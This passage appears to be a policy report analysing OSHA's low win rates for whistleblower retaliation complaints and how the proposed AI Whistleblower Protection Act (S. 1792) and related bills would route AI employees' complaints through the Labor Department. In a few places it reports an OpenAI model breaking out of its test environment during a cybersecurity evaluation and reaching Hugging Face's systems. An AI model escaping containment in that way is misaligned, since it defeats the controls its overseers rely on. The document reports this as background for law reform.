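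Some legal bars were clear, such as the deadline, which was then 90 days. Others depended on how judges read the statute. In *Allen v. Stewart Enterprises*, employees had reported faulty interest calculations, late refunds and improper accounting. The judge ruled that SOX did not protect them because they couldn't connect the errors to a broader scheme of intentional fraud. But another judge protected an airline worker who had reported a colleague for using company time and materials to make sculptures for retiring coworkers. The judge reasoned that the colleague must have used the mail or wires for his sculpture business. Moberly found that narrow readings like the one in *Allen* were much more common.

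These figures show where claims failed, but not whether the employer had retaliated. A worker who misses a 90-day filing deadline by one day may have a strong case or no case, and OSHA can dismiss the complaint as late without finding out which.

### How OSHA judged causation

In 121 cases, the only dispute was whether the worker's report had contributed to the punishment. These workers had met every other legal requirement, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a causation test that favors workers, but OSHA ruled for only 13 of them, or 11 percent. Judges ruled for the worker in five of the nine comparable cases.

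OSHA ruled that 84 of the 121 workers had failed to show even that their report was a contributing factor. In the other 37 cases, the employer had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report, and OSHA decided that 24 employers had proved this.

Moberly concluded that OSHA was probably misapplying the test. The general chapters of its manual at the time explained causation using the section 11(c) standard, which is harder for employees to meet. OSHA had also received no extra money for SOX cases and could not subpoena evidence, so investigators may have accepted employers' explanations too readily.

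The contrast with judges is weaker than it looks because the judges' figure covers only nine cases and leaves out 16 in which they ruled against the worker on both causation and a legal ground. When all losses involving causation are counted, workers won 20 percent of cases before judges (5 of 25) and 8 percent at OSHA (13 of 160). Judges also heard only appealed cases that had not settled. The gap suggests that OSHA made poor decisions, but differences between the cases could also explain it.

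### What happened after 2005

Workers then did worse under SOX. Moberly (2012) reports in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* that workers had won 1.8 percent of the 1,260 cases OSHA decided by the end of 2011. In fiscal years 2006 to 2008, OSHA ruled for the employer 488 times in a row.

If each worker had kept the earlier 3.6 percent chance of winning, the odds of 488 straight losses would have been about one in 60 million, so chance can't explain the run. Moberly blames weak investigations and narrow rulings by the judges and the Administrative Review Board. In May 2006 the board made it harder to hold a public company responsible for retaliation by a private subsidiary. That September it required workers to connect their reports "definitively and specifically" to one of the kinds of fraud listed in SOX. But the run began in October 2005, before either ruling, so they could have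 prolonged it but not started it. Employers may also have been settling the cases they expected to lose. In fiscal 2007, OSHA found for no SOX complainants, but at least 35 received settlement payments.

Later changes in the law offer a rough test of how much the legal obstacles mattered. In 2010 Congress doubled the SOX deadline to 180 days and extended the statute to many subsidiaries. Moberly reported in 2012 that new appointees at OSHA and the board had begun to remove other obstacles. The win rate should have risen if these obstacles were the main reason it was low, but OSHA figures for fiscal 2018 to 2023 show nine SOX merit findings and 466 dismissals, a win rate of 1.9 percent.

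The share of SOX complainants who won or settled rose from 14 percent in Moberly's first study to 21 percent in the later period. The longer deadline may have helped some workers get settlements, but stricter intake could also explain the rise.

In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that SOX complainants don't have to prove that their employer intended to retaliate. Fisher Phillips' *FP Snapshot on Workplace Safety* points out that the ruling did not address the harder test under section 11(c). Yet complainants' win rate at OSHA under section 11(c), calculated the same way, was 1.5 percent, close to the SOX rate. The causation test may therefore matter less at OSHA than the statutes suggest, although a section 11(c) merit finding also depends on whether the government's lawyers will sue.

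When OSHA screens complaints at intake, it can mix legal rules with judgments about the facts. *How We Investigate Whistleblower Complaints under the OSH Act* (2025), an OSHA leaflet for workers, lists common reasons that the agency may not investigate a complaint, including both late filing and that the employer's actions were unrelated to the worker's safety concern. The second reason makes sense if the worker never alleged a connection, but if she did, an investigation is supposed to test whether there was one.

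### Are most complaints weak?

Corporate defense lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity (2010) that SOX complainants rarely win because their complaints are weak. These lawyers see many complaints, but they are paid to argue against them. The reasons complainants give for withdrawing rarely show whether their complaints were weak. Of the 72 who withdrew their complaints from OSHA in Moberly's first study, about 52 gave no reason, and only two conceded that they couldn't prove the basic elements of retaliation.

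Research on companies gives some reason to doubt the lawyers' view. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* compared companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with similar companies without complaints. The study covered 317 public companies and complaints from 2003 to 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. Before the complaints, the companies with complaints were significantly more likely than the others to have misreported their finances. Afterward, their misreporting and aggressive tax practices declined for at least two years.

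If most complainants had invented their concerns, their companies' accounts should have looked ordinary. But Wilde's result doesn't show that these workers had reported the misconduct, or that their employers had punished them for it. A company in financial trouble might be more likely both to misstate its accounts and to lay people off, and some of those people might file unfounded complaints.

Another study looked at cases in which the government had already acted against a company for financial misconduct. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports that company penalties were $30.5 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one. Most of the whistleblower allegations came from OSHA complaints, but the researchers couldn't tell whether prosecutors or the SEC had used them. The study shows that some OSHA complainants worked at companies involved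 in serious fraud, but not how common such complainants are, because it covers only cases the government chose to pursue.

Complaints about hazards, rather than retaliation, provide indirect evidence on whether the threat of losing a job mainly silences people with weak complaints. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from losing a job. After these increases, workers filed more safety complaints, and violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the extra complaints seem to have been valid. The effects were concentrated at companies where retaliation was more likely.

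A low win rate could also be good news if the law deterred most retaliation and left mainly baseless claims. The evidence for this is mixed. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) attributes 14 percent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of state court rulings that let workers sue over such firings. However, a 2022 version found that anti-retaliation statutes improved safety only where employers faced strong enough penalties. Section 11(c) payments averaged about $5,000 in fiscal 2007, so it seems unlikely that the federal law had deterred most retaliation.

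Surveys also suggest that retaliation is fairly common. Moberly cites a survey in which 22 percent of employees who had reported misconduct in 2011 said they suffered retaliation, up from 12 percent in 2007. These figures are self-reported, and few of the employees would have gone to OSHA.

### Do busy offices overlook valid complaints?

The auditors who found missing steps in investigation files did not test whether OSHA reached the wrong result. Three business school researchers came closer to testing this, using hazard complaints. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025) summarizes their analysis of more than 285,000 complaints to OSHA from 2012 to 2019.

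OSHA was less likely to inspect workplaces with larger shares of minority employees, especially Black employees. When it did inspect workplaces with more Black employees, it found more serious problems and imposed larger penalties. This suggests that OSHA required stronger evidence before acting on complaints from these workplaces, not that the complaints were weaker. If so, some valid complaints did not lead to an inspection. The disparity was larger in OSHA offices short of resources.

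The study does not directly measure the whistleblower program, and a missing guardrail is easier to confirm than a manager's motive. But whistleblower investigators have heavy caseloads and must also decide which complaints deserve their time, and the same pressure probably leads them to overlook some valid complaints.

Recent research on OSHA complaints seems to have focused on hazards and employer behavior, so it doesn't show how much a lawyer improves a worker's chance of proving retaliation. If lawyers make a large difference, some claims that look weak in OSHA's files may be sound but badly presented by the worker.

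### Comparison with other employment claims

OSHA is not the only agency that usually rules for employers. The table compares its results with those of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates discrimination complaints, and the federal courts. Moberly collected the older figures, and the newer ones come from OSHA's outcome tables. All the figures exclude settlements and withdrawals.

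| Type of case | Period | Decided for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| SOX complaints at OSHA | August 2002 to July 2005 | 3.6% |
| SOX complaints at OSHA | Fiscal 2018–23 | 1.9% |
| AIR21 complaints at OSHA | Fiscal 2003–05 | 9.8% |
| AIR21 complaints at OSHA | Fiscal 2018–23 | 3.8% |
| ERA complaints at OSHA | Fiscal 2003–05 | 2.9% |
| ERA complaints at OSHA | Fiscal 2018–23 | 2.2% |
| Age discrimination at the EEOC | Fiscal 2003–05 | 5.2% |
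| Disability discrimination at the EEOC | Fiscal 2003–05 | 9.1% |
| Sexual harassment at the EEOC | Fiscal 2003–05 | 14.1% |
| Employment cases in federal court | Filed 1979–2000 | 13.0% |

The EEOC is the closest comparison. Like OSHA, it takes complaints from people without lawyers and looks for reasonable cause. It ruled against about nine in ten workers, which suggests that OSHA's low win rate comes partly from something the two agencies share, possibly many weak complaints, the difficulty of proving an employer's motives, or thin investigations.

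The comparison is still imperfect. Workers can get permission to sue and leave the EEOC before it reaches a finding, and those with the strongest cases may be the ones who leave. Discrimination claims also involve different factual questions and legal tests from whistleblower claims. In federal court, lawyers turn away many weak claims before filing, and scholars estimate that more than 60 percent of civil cases settle.

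Workers win much more often at trial than at OSHA. They won 39.5 percent of federal employment discrimination trials in 2001 and 63 percent of whistleblower firing trials in California in 1998 and 1999. But a case that reaches trial has usually survived an employer's attempt to have it thrown out, so the fairer comparison is with OSHA's 11 percent rate in cases about causation alone, not its overall rate.

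### Which explanation has the most support?

Moberly's first study allows a rough estimate of how much legal rules and OSHA's judgments on causation each contributed to the low win rate. OSHA found for the worker in 13 of 361 decisions. If it had ignored every legal bar, and the excluded workers had won as often as those whose cases turned on causation alone, there would have been about 36 wins, or 10 percent. If the legal bars had stayed, but workers had won causation disputes as often as in federal discrimination trials, there would have been about 48 wins, or 13 percent. With both changes, the rate would have been about 37 percent. These assumptions are generous, since some excluded claims were surely weak and cases that reach trial are stronger than average.

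Legal rules are the best-supported explanation for the low win rate, at least for SOX, because OSHA and the judges gave them as reasons in most of the decisions that workers lost. That evidence is about 20 years old, though, and the win rate did not recover after Congress relaxed some of the rules.

Poor investigations are the second reason few complainants win. OSHA's own reviewers found cases in which investigators had misjudged the evidence, and workers did better on causation before judges than before OSHA. Nobody has measured how many results better investigations would have changed.

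Of the three explanations, the claim that most complaints are weak has the least direct support, and Wilde's findings count somewhat against it. But the EEOC's similar record is consistent with it, and nobody has reinvestigated a random sample of dismissed complaints to find out how many were sound. Weak complaints could still account for more losses than either of the other explanations.

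## What the federal AI whistleblower bills would send to the Labor Department

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, is the leading proposal to protect AI employees who report dangers. It would send their retaliation complaints to the Labor Department, which would handle them under the rules of AIR21, the aviation statute, but it provides no money or staff for the work. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. Congress Docket, a website that summarizes bills, describes a House version, H.R. 3460, with the same procedure. An amendment to the annual defense bill and a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, both from June 2026, would also protect AI employees.

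### Why the sponsors want a new law

AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former employees from reporting problems to the government, according to the office of Senator Chris Coons, one of the bill's sponsors (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI. In 2024 he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, risking the loss of nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

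Existing law also leaves a gap for private-sector employees who report dangers that are legal. An engineer at a publicly traded AI company can seek protection under SOX if she reports that the company misled its shareholders, but she may have no federal protection if she reports that a model could help someone build a weapon and no law forbids releasing it. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about lawful dangers, but only from government employees.

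### Which workers and reports the bill protects

The U.S. Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, not just AI developers. For example, a bank employee could use the law after reporting that the bank's lending model broke federal discrimination rules. The bill's definitions are meant to exclude common products that contain AI, such as word processors, but the Labor Department could still receive complaints from nearly every industry.

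The bill protects reports about:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

The worker needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. She can report it to a regulator, the Attorney General, another law enforcement agency or a member of Congress, but journalists aren't listed. She can also tell her supervisor, or a colleague she reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or stop it.

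Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill's defining feature to be its protection for reports of danger. They describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government about that risk beforehand. Unlike the bill, California's SB 53 protects safety warnings only if they concern "catastrophic" risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

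The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. But courts applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen, and how serious it would be. An employee who reports that a model about to go on sale gives detailed instructions for making a toxin should meet this test easily. An employee who warns, even correctly, that her company's research could produce an uncontrollable system in five years may find it much harder to meet.

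The bill also protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, which may not cover reports of the danger itself. Suppose a researcher discovers a serious flaw, tells her manager the same day, and is fired the next. The company could argue that it had not yet failed to do anything when she made her report. A judge might reject that argument because firing the person who found the flaw is not an appropriate response to it, but the drafters could avoid the dispute by protecting reports of the danger too.

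### From the Labor Department to federal court

The researcher would first have to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. S. 1792 sets no filing deadline, so AIR21's 90-day limit would presumably apply. The department would notify the employer and everyone else she named in the complaint.

The bill also adopts AIR21's burdens of proof, including the "contributing factor" test.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a case in which this test could have mattered. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If the bill had been law and had covered her reports, she could have won by showing that they contributed to her firing, unless the company proved by clear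 and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. The timing of the firing would have helped her case, but investigators would still have needed to examine the discrimination allegation.

Like SOX, the bill has a kick-out that lets the employee move her claim to federal district court after 180 days. Either side can then ask for a jury. The bill bars lawsuits filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the key facts. It also sets a ten-year outer limit, which seems redundant if the six-year limit always applies.

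These long periods could mislead an employee who doesn't have a lawyer. She can sue only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department, and she may have just 90 days to file it. If she waits a year because she has heard that the deadline is six years, she could lose the right to do either. The bill's drafters could prevent this by writing a longer complaint deadline into the text, as Congress did when it raised the SOX deadline to 180 days.

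### What an employee could win

An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs and expert witness fees. The Secretary or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. Because the bill adopts AIR21's procedures, the department could presumably also order preliminary reinstatement.

Doubling back pay helps people most when they are out of work for a long time. If a researcher loses $25,000 a month and needs ten months to find a job that pays as much, she would recover $500,000 plus interest, compared with $250,000 under AIR21. If a competitor hires her after one month, she would recover only $50,000, however badly the company treated her.

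Much of an AI employee's pay can be in company shares, and the bill doesn't define back pay. If a court counted $2 million in lost shares as back pay, which the bill doubles, the company would owe $4 million. If the court treated them as ordinary compensatory damages, it would owe $2 million. Employers and employees would probably litigate this question early on, because it could affect the award more than the salary does.

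The bill also states that no contract or workplace policy can waive or change these rights, including an agreement that requires arbitration or mediation first. A company therefore could not use an arbitration clause to keep a retaliation claim away from the Labor Department or a court.

This clause would only partly solve Kokotajlo's problem. OpenAI threatened his equity because he would not sign an agreement, while the bill forbids punishment for making a protected report. If he had signed, the agreement could not have removed his protection under the bill for going to a regulator. But the bill doesn't generally ban non-disparagement agreements, so a promise not to criticize the company in the press might still have been enforceable.

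### The three proposals compared

Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment to the Senate's defense bill on June 24, 2026. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to those in S. 1792, which is the basis for "likely the same" in the table. They also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. The table's information on the Act's whistleblower provisions comes from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by Trahan's office.

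| | S. 1792 | Defense bill amendment | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers protected | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Employees and contractors | Employees and independent contractors |
| Reports protected | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to dangers, security lapses | Likely the same | Violations of federal AI law |
| Who receives complaints | Secretary of Labor | Likely the same | Summary names no agency |
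| OSHA named | No | Likely the same | Not in the summary |
| Federal court | After 180 days | Likely the same | Summary gives no waiting period |
| Burden of proof | AIR21 | Likely the same | Summary gives none |
| Back pay | Double, with interest | Likely the same | Double, with interest |
| Money or staff for complaints | None | Likely the same | None in the summary |

The proposals differ most clearly in the reports they protect. Under the House draft, as its sponsors summarize it, an employee would have to connect her concern to a violation of federal AI law. The draft would create some of that law by requiring AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An employee could therefore point to a violation if her company skipped a test promised in its plan, but she might have no violation to report if the company fully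 followed an inadequate plan.

For three years, the draft would also override state and local laws that specifically target AI model development. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as raising the leading state anti-retaliation laws to national standards. That would help workers in states with no such law. But some workers would be worse off if the draft replaced a state law that protected warnings about dangers with one that protected only reports of violations.

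### Status in December 2026

S. 1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day its sponsors introduced it. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, an undated page on a bill-tracking site, shows the bill still in committee and lists no hearings or other activity. The bill expires if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

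The defense bill has a better chance, because Congress passes one every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as number 6115, one of more than 370 that senators submitted on the same day. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which here means that senators could bring it up later, not that the Senate had approved or rejected it. Even without a Senate vote on the amendment, House and Senate negotiators could include its language in the final bill.

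Those negotiations seem to have continued well into the autumn. On October 6, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees. In an undated update, POGO, a watchdog group, called the bill "almost done". Neither source shows that the final bill keeps the amendment, so AI employees cannot assume it protects them.

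The Great American AI Act was still a draft in August. That month, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act, a newer AI bill, in September and add language on containing AI systems, in response to the Hugging Face incident. Like the defense bill, the FRONTIER Act could give supporters of whistleblower protections another way to get them through Congress.

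### Which office would do the work

S. 1792 doesn't mention OSHA. It sends complaints to the Secretary of Labor, as AIR21 does, and the Secretary can choose which office handles them. Today that would most likely be OSHA, but under the department's plan for fiscal 2027, it would probably be the proposed Office of Civil Rights. An employee's rights would be the same in either case, but the investigator's experience and caseload might differ.

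The bill doesn't authorize any spending or new positions. Congress generally decides agency budgets in separate laws, but OSHA has repeatedly taken on new statutes without a matching increase in staff. Unless Congress adds money in another law, AI complaints would compete with aviation, securities and other cases for the same investigators.

The House draft would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI systems. It would also let the Secretary of Labor hire up to 20 AI experts, but that provision is in the part of the draft about labor market data, so the experts would presumably study how AI affects jobs rather than investigate retaliation.

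### Is the Labor Department the right place?

S. 1792 has support from many groups, including the National Employment Law Project and the Secure AI Project, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. Using the Labor Department has practical advantages. It already has investigators, judges and an appeals board that apply AIR21's rules, so it would not need to create a new procedure. Decades of decisions in aviation and similar cases would also help both sides predict how a judge will apply the "contributing factor" test.

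It is also cheap for the employee. She can complain without a lawyer or a filing fee, and the government pays for the investigation. This could matter even to a well-paid researcher, because suing a large AI company in federal court can be expensive. An early investigation might also persuade the company to settle before either side has spent much.

The main argument for direct access to court is that employees should not have to wait 180 days for a process that may not help them. OSHA investigations averaged about nine months in early 2020, so many employees would be able to take their cases to court before OSHA reached a result. In court, a judge can order the company to hand over internal messages and test records. S. 1792 gives the department's investigators no subpoena power, and OSHA's manual doesn't provide for subpoenas in AIR21 cases.

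The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already lets people who report securities violations to the SEC sue over retaliation in federal court without going to the Labor Department first. S. 1792 has the same double back pay and the same six-, three- and ten-year limits, but employees would have to file with the department first and could sue only if it had not issued a final decision within six months. Weak claims could reach court this way too, which undercuts an objection employers could raise, that direct access would expose them to expensive lawsuits over claims an investigator would have dismissed.

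Congress could let employees choose between asking the department to investigate, which they could still do without a lawyer, and suing at once, which would suit those with a lawyer and strong evidence. Missing the 90-day deadline would also do less harm, because the employee could still sue.

The argument for another agency is about expertise. An investigator has to decide whether the employee reasonably believed that the company was mishandling a substantial and specific danger, though not whether the AI system is in fact dangerous. In an aviation case, the investigator can compare the mechanic's concern with a maintenance rule. Many AI risks have no such rule, and experts disagree about how serious the risks are. CAISI would be better placed to judge whether the employee's belief was reasonable.

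But CAISI's job is to test AI and write voluntary standards, not to investigate why companies fire people. Under the House draft, it could also collect fees from large AI developers, which might make employees doubt its independence. It would be simpler for the Labor Department to decide whether a company retaliated and ask CAISI for technical advice when needed.

The danger the employee reported also has to be investigated, but S. 1792 names no agency to receive her report from the Labor Department. If she has told only her manager, the department could investigate her dismissal, and even order the company to reinstate her, without any AI regulator learning what she had found.

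## What the record predicts for complaints by AI employees

If S. 1792 became law and AI cases had the same outcomes as SOX cases, about one in five docketed complaints would end in a settlement or, occasionally, a merit finding for the employee. Most of the others would be dismissed. The bill has never applied to anyone, so any forecast must rely on figures from other statutes.

### Why SOX is the closest match

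People who complain under SOX typically have inside knowledge of a company's finances, and the employer is often a large corporation with several lawyers. The investigator has to learn technical terms to follow the evidence. A safety researcher at an AI company would bring a similar case. The legal rules would also be similar, because S. 1792 has the same "contributing factor" test and would let employees sue in federal court after the same 180 days.

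SOX outcomes may still be slightly better than AI employees should expect. SOX complainants have 180 days to file, while AI employees would presumably have 90. An accountant can usually cite a securities law or an accounting rule, but a researcher who warns of a danger may have no rule to cite. Aviation cases provide a check on the first problem, because AIR21 has the 90-day deadline and the bill would use its procedure. Nuclear cases provide a check on the second, because the complainants are often engineers whose warnings can concern accidents that haven't happened.

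Section 11(c) produces most of OSHA's cases but is a poor guide, because its causation test is harder and the worker can't sue.

The table applies each statute's rates for fiscal 2018 to 2023, calculated from OSHA's annual tables, to 100 docketed complaints. The SOX column adds up to 99 because of rounding.

| Outcome per 100 docketed complaints | SOX | Aviation (AIR21) | Nuclear (ERA) |
|---|---|---|---|
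| Merit finding | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Settlement | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Dismissal | 58 | 68 | 57 |
| Withdrawal | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Move to federal court | 11 | Not available | 4 |
| Determinations behind the figures | 803 | 484 | 159 |

Aviation workers seem to do worse than SOX complainants, but unlike SOX complainants, they can't move their cases to court. Dismissals and moves to court together account for 69 in 100 SOX cases, while dismissals alone account for 68 in 100 aviation cases. Results are similar under the consumer finance statute, which, like SOX, covers financial misconduct and lets workers move their cases to court. Of its 192 determinations, 41 (21 percent) were positive.

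The nuclear figure is higher but is based on few cases. The SOX rate also varies, from 15 percent positive outcomes in fiscal 2019 to 24 percent the next year. A reasonable forecast for AI employees is therefore 15 to 30 positive outcomes per 100 docketed complaints, with no more than about three merit findings. Some employees who moved their complaints to court would also win or settle there.

The forecast leaves out complaints that fail at intake. OSHA dockets roughly a quarter of the complaints it receives. AI employees with lawyers should do better, but even if OSHA docketed half of their complaints, 100 filings would produce only about 10 positive outcomes at the SOX rate.

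### A dismissed safety researcher, month by month

Suppose S. 1792 is law, and a safety researcher in San Francisco is testing a model that her company will soon release. She finds that the model can break into hospital networks, and that the filter meant to block such requests fails one time in five. She emails her manager on February 1. The company adjusts the filter and keeps the release date. On February 15 she writes again, arguing that the adjustment isn't enough. On March 1 the company fires her for sending test results to an outside evaluator without permission.

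In March, her salary stops, her shares stop vesting and she loses access to her work files. She has until May 30 to file a complaint. She finds a lawyer and files on April 1.

In April, an investigator interviews her to check that she has alleged all four elements of retaliation. She has the emails to her manager, and the company fired her two weeks after the second one. OSHA dockets the complaint on April 21 and notifies the company.

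The company's written defense arrives on May 11. Its lawyers argue that the company changed the filter in response to her warning and would have fired anyone who shared confidential results. OSHA's 60-day limit for the investigation passes on May 31, and the agency faces no consequences for missing it.

In June and July, she answers the company's defense in writing. The investigator, who may receive more than 35 new cases a year, interviews her manager with the company's lawyer present and asks for internal messages about the decision to fire her. The company provides some and withholds others as trade secrets.

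In August, the investigator contacts the complainant's former coworkers. These interviews are private, but the coworkers have jobs and unvested shares to protect, and some don't reply.

The 180 days end on September 28. She has been out of work for seven months and can now take the claim to federal court. If OSHA's investigation took 279 days, the average in early 2020, the agency would issue its findings in early January.

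Her lawyer would probably tell her to go to court if the messages matter, because a judge can order the company to produce them. Staying with OSHA would cost less, but if OSHA dismissed her complaint, she would be waiting for a Labor Department judge. The department projects a 22-month pendency for these cases in fiscal 2027, and that assumes the judges' office hires 31 more people.

### What the investigator would have to understand

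Most of the questions in her case have little to do with AI.

| Question | Useful evidence | Technical knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did she reasonably believe that the company was mishandling a substantial and specific danger? | Her emails, the test results, the changes to the filter | Considerable |
| Did the people who fired her know about her warnings? | Email recipients, notes of meetings | None |
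| Did she break the confidentiality rule? | The policy, her message to the evaluator, the company's agreement with the evaluator | A little |
| Would the company have fired her anyway? | Its treatment of others who shared results, the date it began looking into her conduct | None |

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, which, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called a "breach of trust".

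Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. An investigator could compare her account with IT requests and mailbox logs, and ask how OpenAI treated other employees who kept access they no longer needed. The investigator wouldn't need to know how a language model works, but OpenAI would hold almost all the records.

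Korbak's case might be harder to investigate because, by his account, OpenAI gave its reason for firing him orally and put nothing in writing. He wrote that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Korbak had been the technical contact for an outside inquiry into the Hugging Face incident by METR and another research group. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. If the reasons exist only in managers' memories, the investigator has to rely on interviews. A company that writes down its reasons months later can also choose them with a lawsuit in mind.

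The dispute also shows a gap in S. 1792. The bill's list of people an employee can report to includes some inside the company but omits outside evaluators. A lawyer could argue that the bill still covers some evaluators, because those with access to internal records are "working for the employer". If that argument fails, an employee fired only for what she told an evaluator could lose at intake. The hypothetical researcher is in a better position because she had already warned her manager twice.

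### Few complaints, and more of them in court

Recent statutes suggest that an AI law would produce little data for years. According to OSHA's tables, the agency docketed 121 complaints under the tax statute in its first five fiscal years. In their first three fiscal years, the money laundering law produced 25 and the antitrust law 15. S. 1792 covers nearly every kind of business, but few workers have inside knowledge of AI dangers, so 5 to 40 docketed complaints a year seems plausible.

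Suppose OSHA docketed 25 AI complaints in three years and decided them all at the same rates as SOX complaints. The most likely result would be about five positive outcomes, but anything from two to nine would be unsurprising. The chance of no merit findings would be roughly 75 percent. A lack of merit findings would therefore be almost no evidence of how well OSHA had handled the cases, even though critics could say that it had never sided with an AI whistleblower.

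In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in developing the most advanced systems, according to NPR. The letter shows that concern about AI is widespread among the people who build it, but it isn't a good basis for estimating how many will file complaints, because signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than accusing one's own employer of retaliation.

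AI employees may have better legal help than most people who complain to OSHA. Many can afford a lawyer, and those who can't may find free help. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, connects insiders with specialized lawyers and offers defense grants. With a think tank, it also published *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), which proposes amendments to the bill. A good lawyer would help an employee file on time, describe all four elements and answer the employer's defense.

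Lawyers would probably also take more cases to court. If a third of AI complainants went to court after 180 days, and OSHA decided the rest in the same proportions as the SOX cases that stayed with the agency, it would record about 15 positive outcomes per 100 complaints instead of 21. OSHA's published rate could therefore fall even if employees were doing better overall.

### Equity, visas and secrecy

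AI employees often have much more to lose than a salary. In self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues, median pay for engineers at Anthropic was about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. OpenAI has paid employees partly in restricted stock and profit-sharing units. Employees can sell their equity only at certain times, so a large part of their savings may be tied up in the company they want to report.

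If the hypothetical researcher earned $557,000, half of it in shares, she would have lost about $320,000 by September 28. Because S. 1792 doubles back pay, she could recover about $640,000 if a court counted the shares as back pay, $480,000 if it treated them as ordinary damages, or $320,000 if it considered their value too speculative to award. These figures ignore interest and any later change in the share price. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on this question as thin and contested, and cite *Shah v. Skillz*, a recent case in which a court held that stock options are not wages.

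Larger claims could raise or lower the settlement rate. A company has more reason to fight a $640,000 claim than a $5,000 one, but AI companies can easily afford such sums, and settling would keep internal messages out of a public trial. Uncertainty about the value of the shares could still prevent some deals, because the two sides may start with very different estimates of the claim's worth. The average payment would almost certainly exceed the $133,575 that SOX complainants received in fiscal 2007.

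Employees on work visas have less time to bargain. Many hold visas, such as the H-1B, that depend on the employer's sponsorship, so losing the job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. Such an employee may decide never to report anything, and so never appear in OSHA's statistics, or may accept a quick, modest settlement, which is counted as a positive outcome.

Confidentiality agreements could also keep complaints from reaching OSHA. Sayidali and colleagues describe a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad agreements blocked them from voicing concerns. S. 1792 would make such an agreement unenforceable against a protected report. But as Gitau and colleagues point out, an employee who doesn't know this or doesn't want to test it in court may still keep quiet.

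For an employee who does complain, the best evidence of danger may be test results that she had no right to take home, and taking them gives the company a separate reason to fire her. She can instead tell the investigator which documents exist and where, but someone still has to obtain them. Complaints about classified work would be even harder to investigate, because an investigator without a security clearance couldn't read the evidence, and S. 1792 has no procedure for this.

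### A danger standard that investigators have never used

OSHA's investigators have long experience judging what a mechanic or an accountant could reasonably believe, but no experience with a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. The court decisions on that phrase concern government employees, whose cases OSHA doesn't handle.

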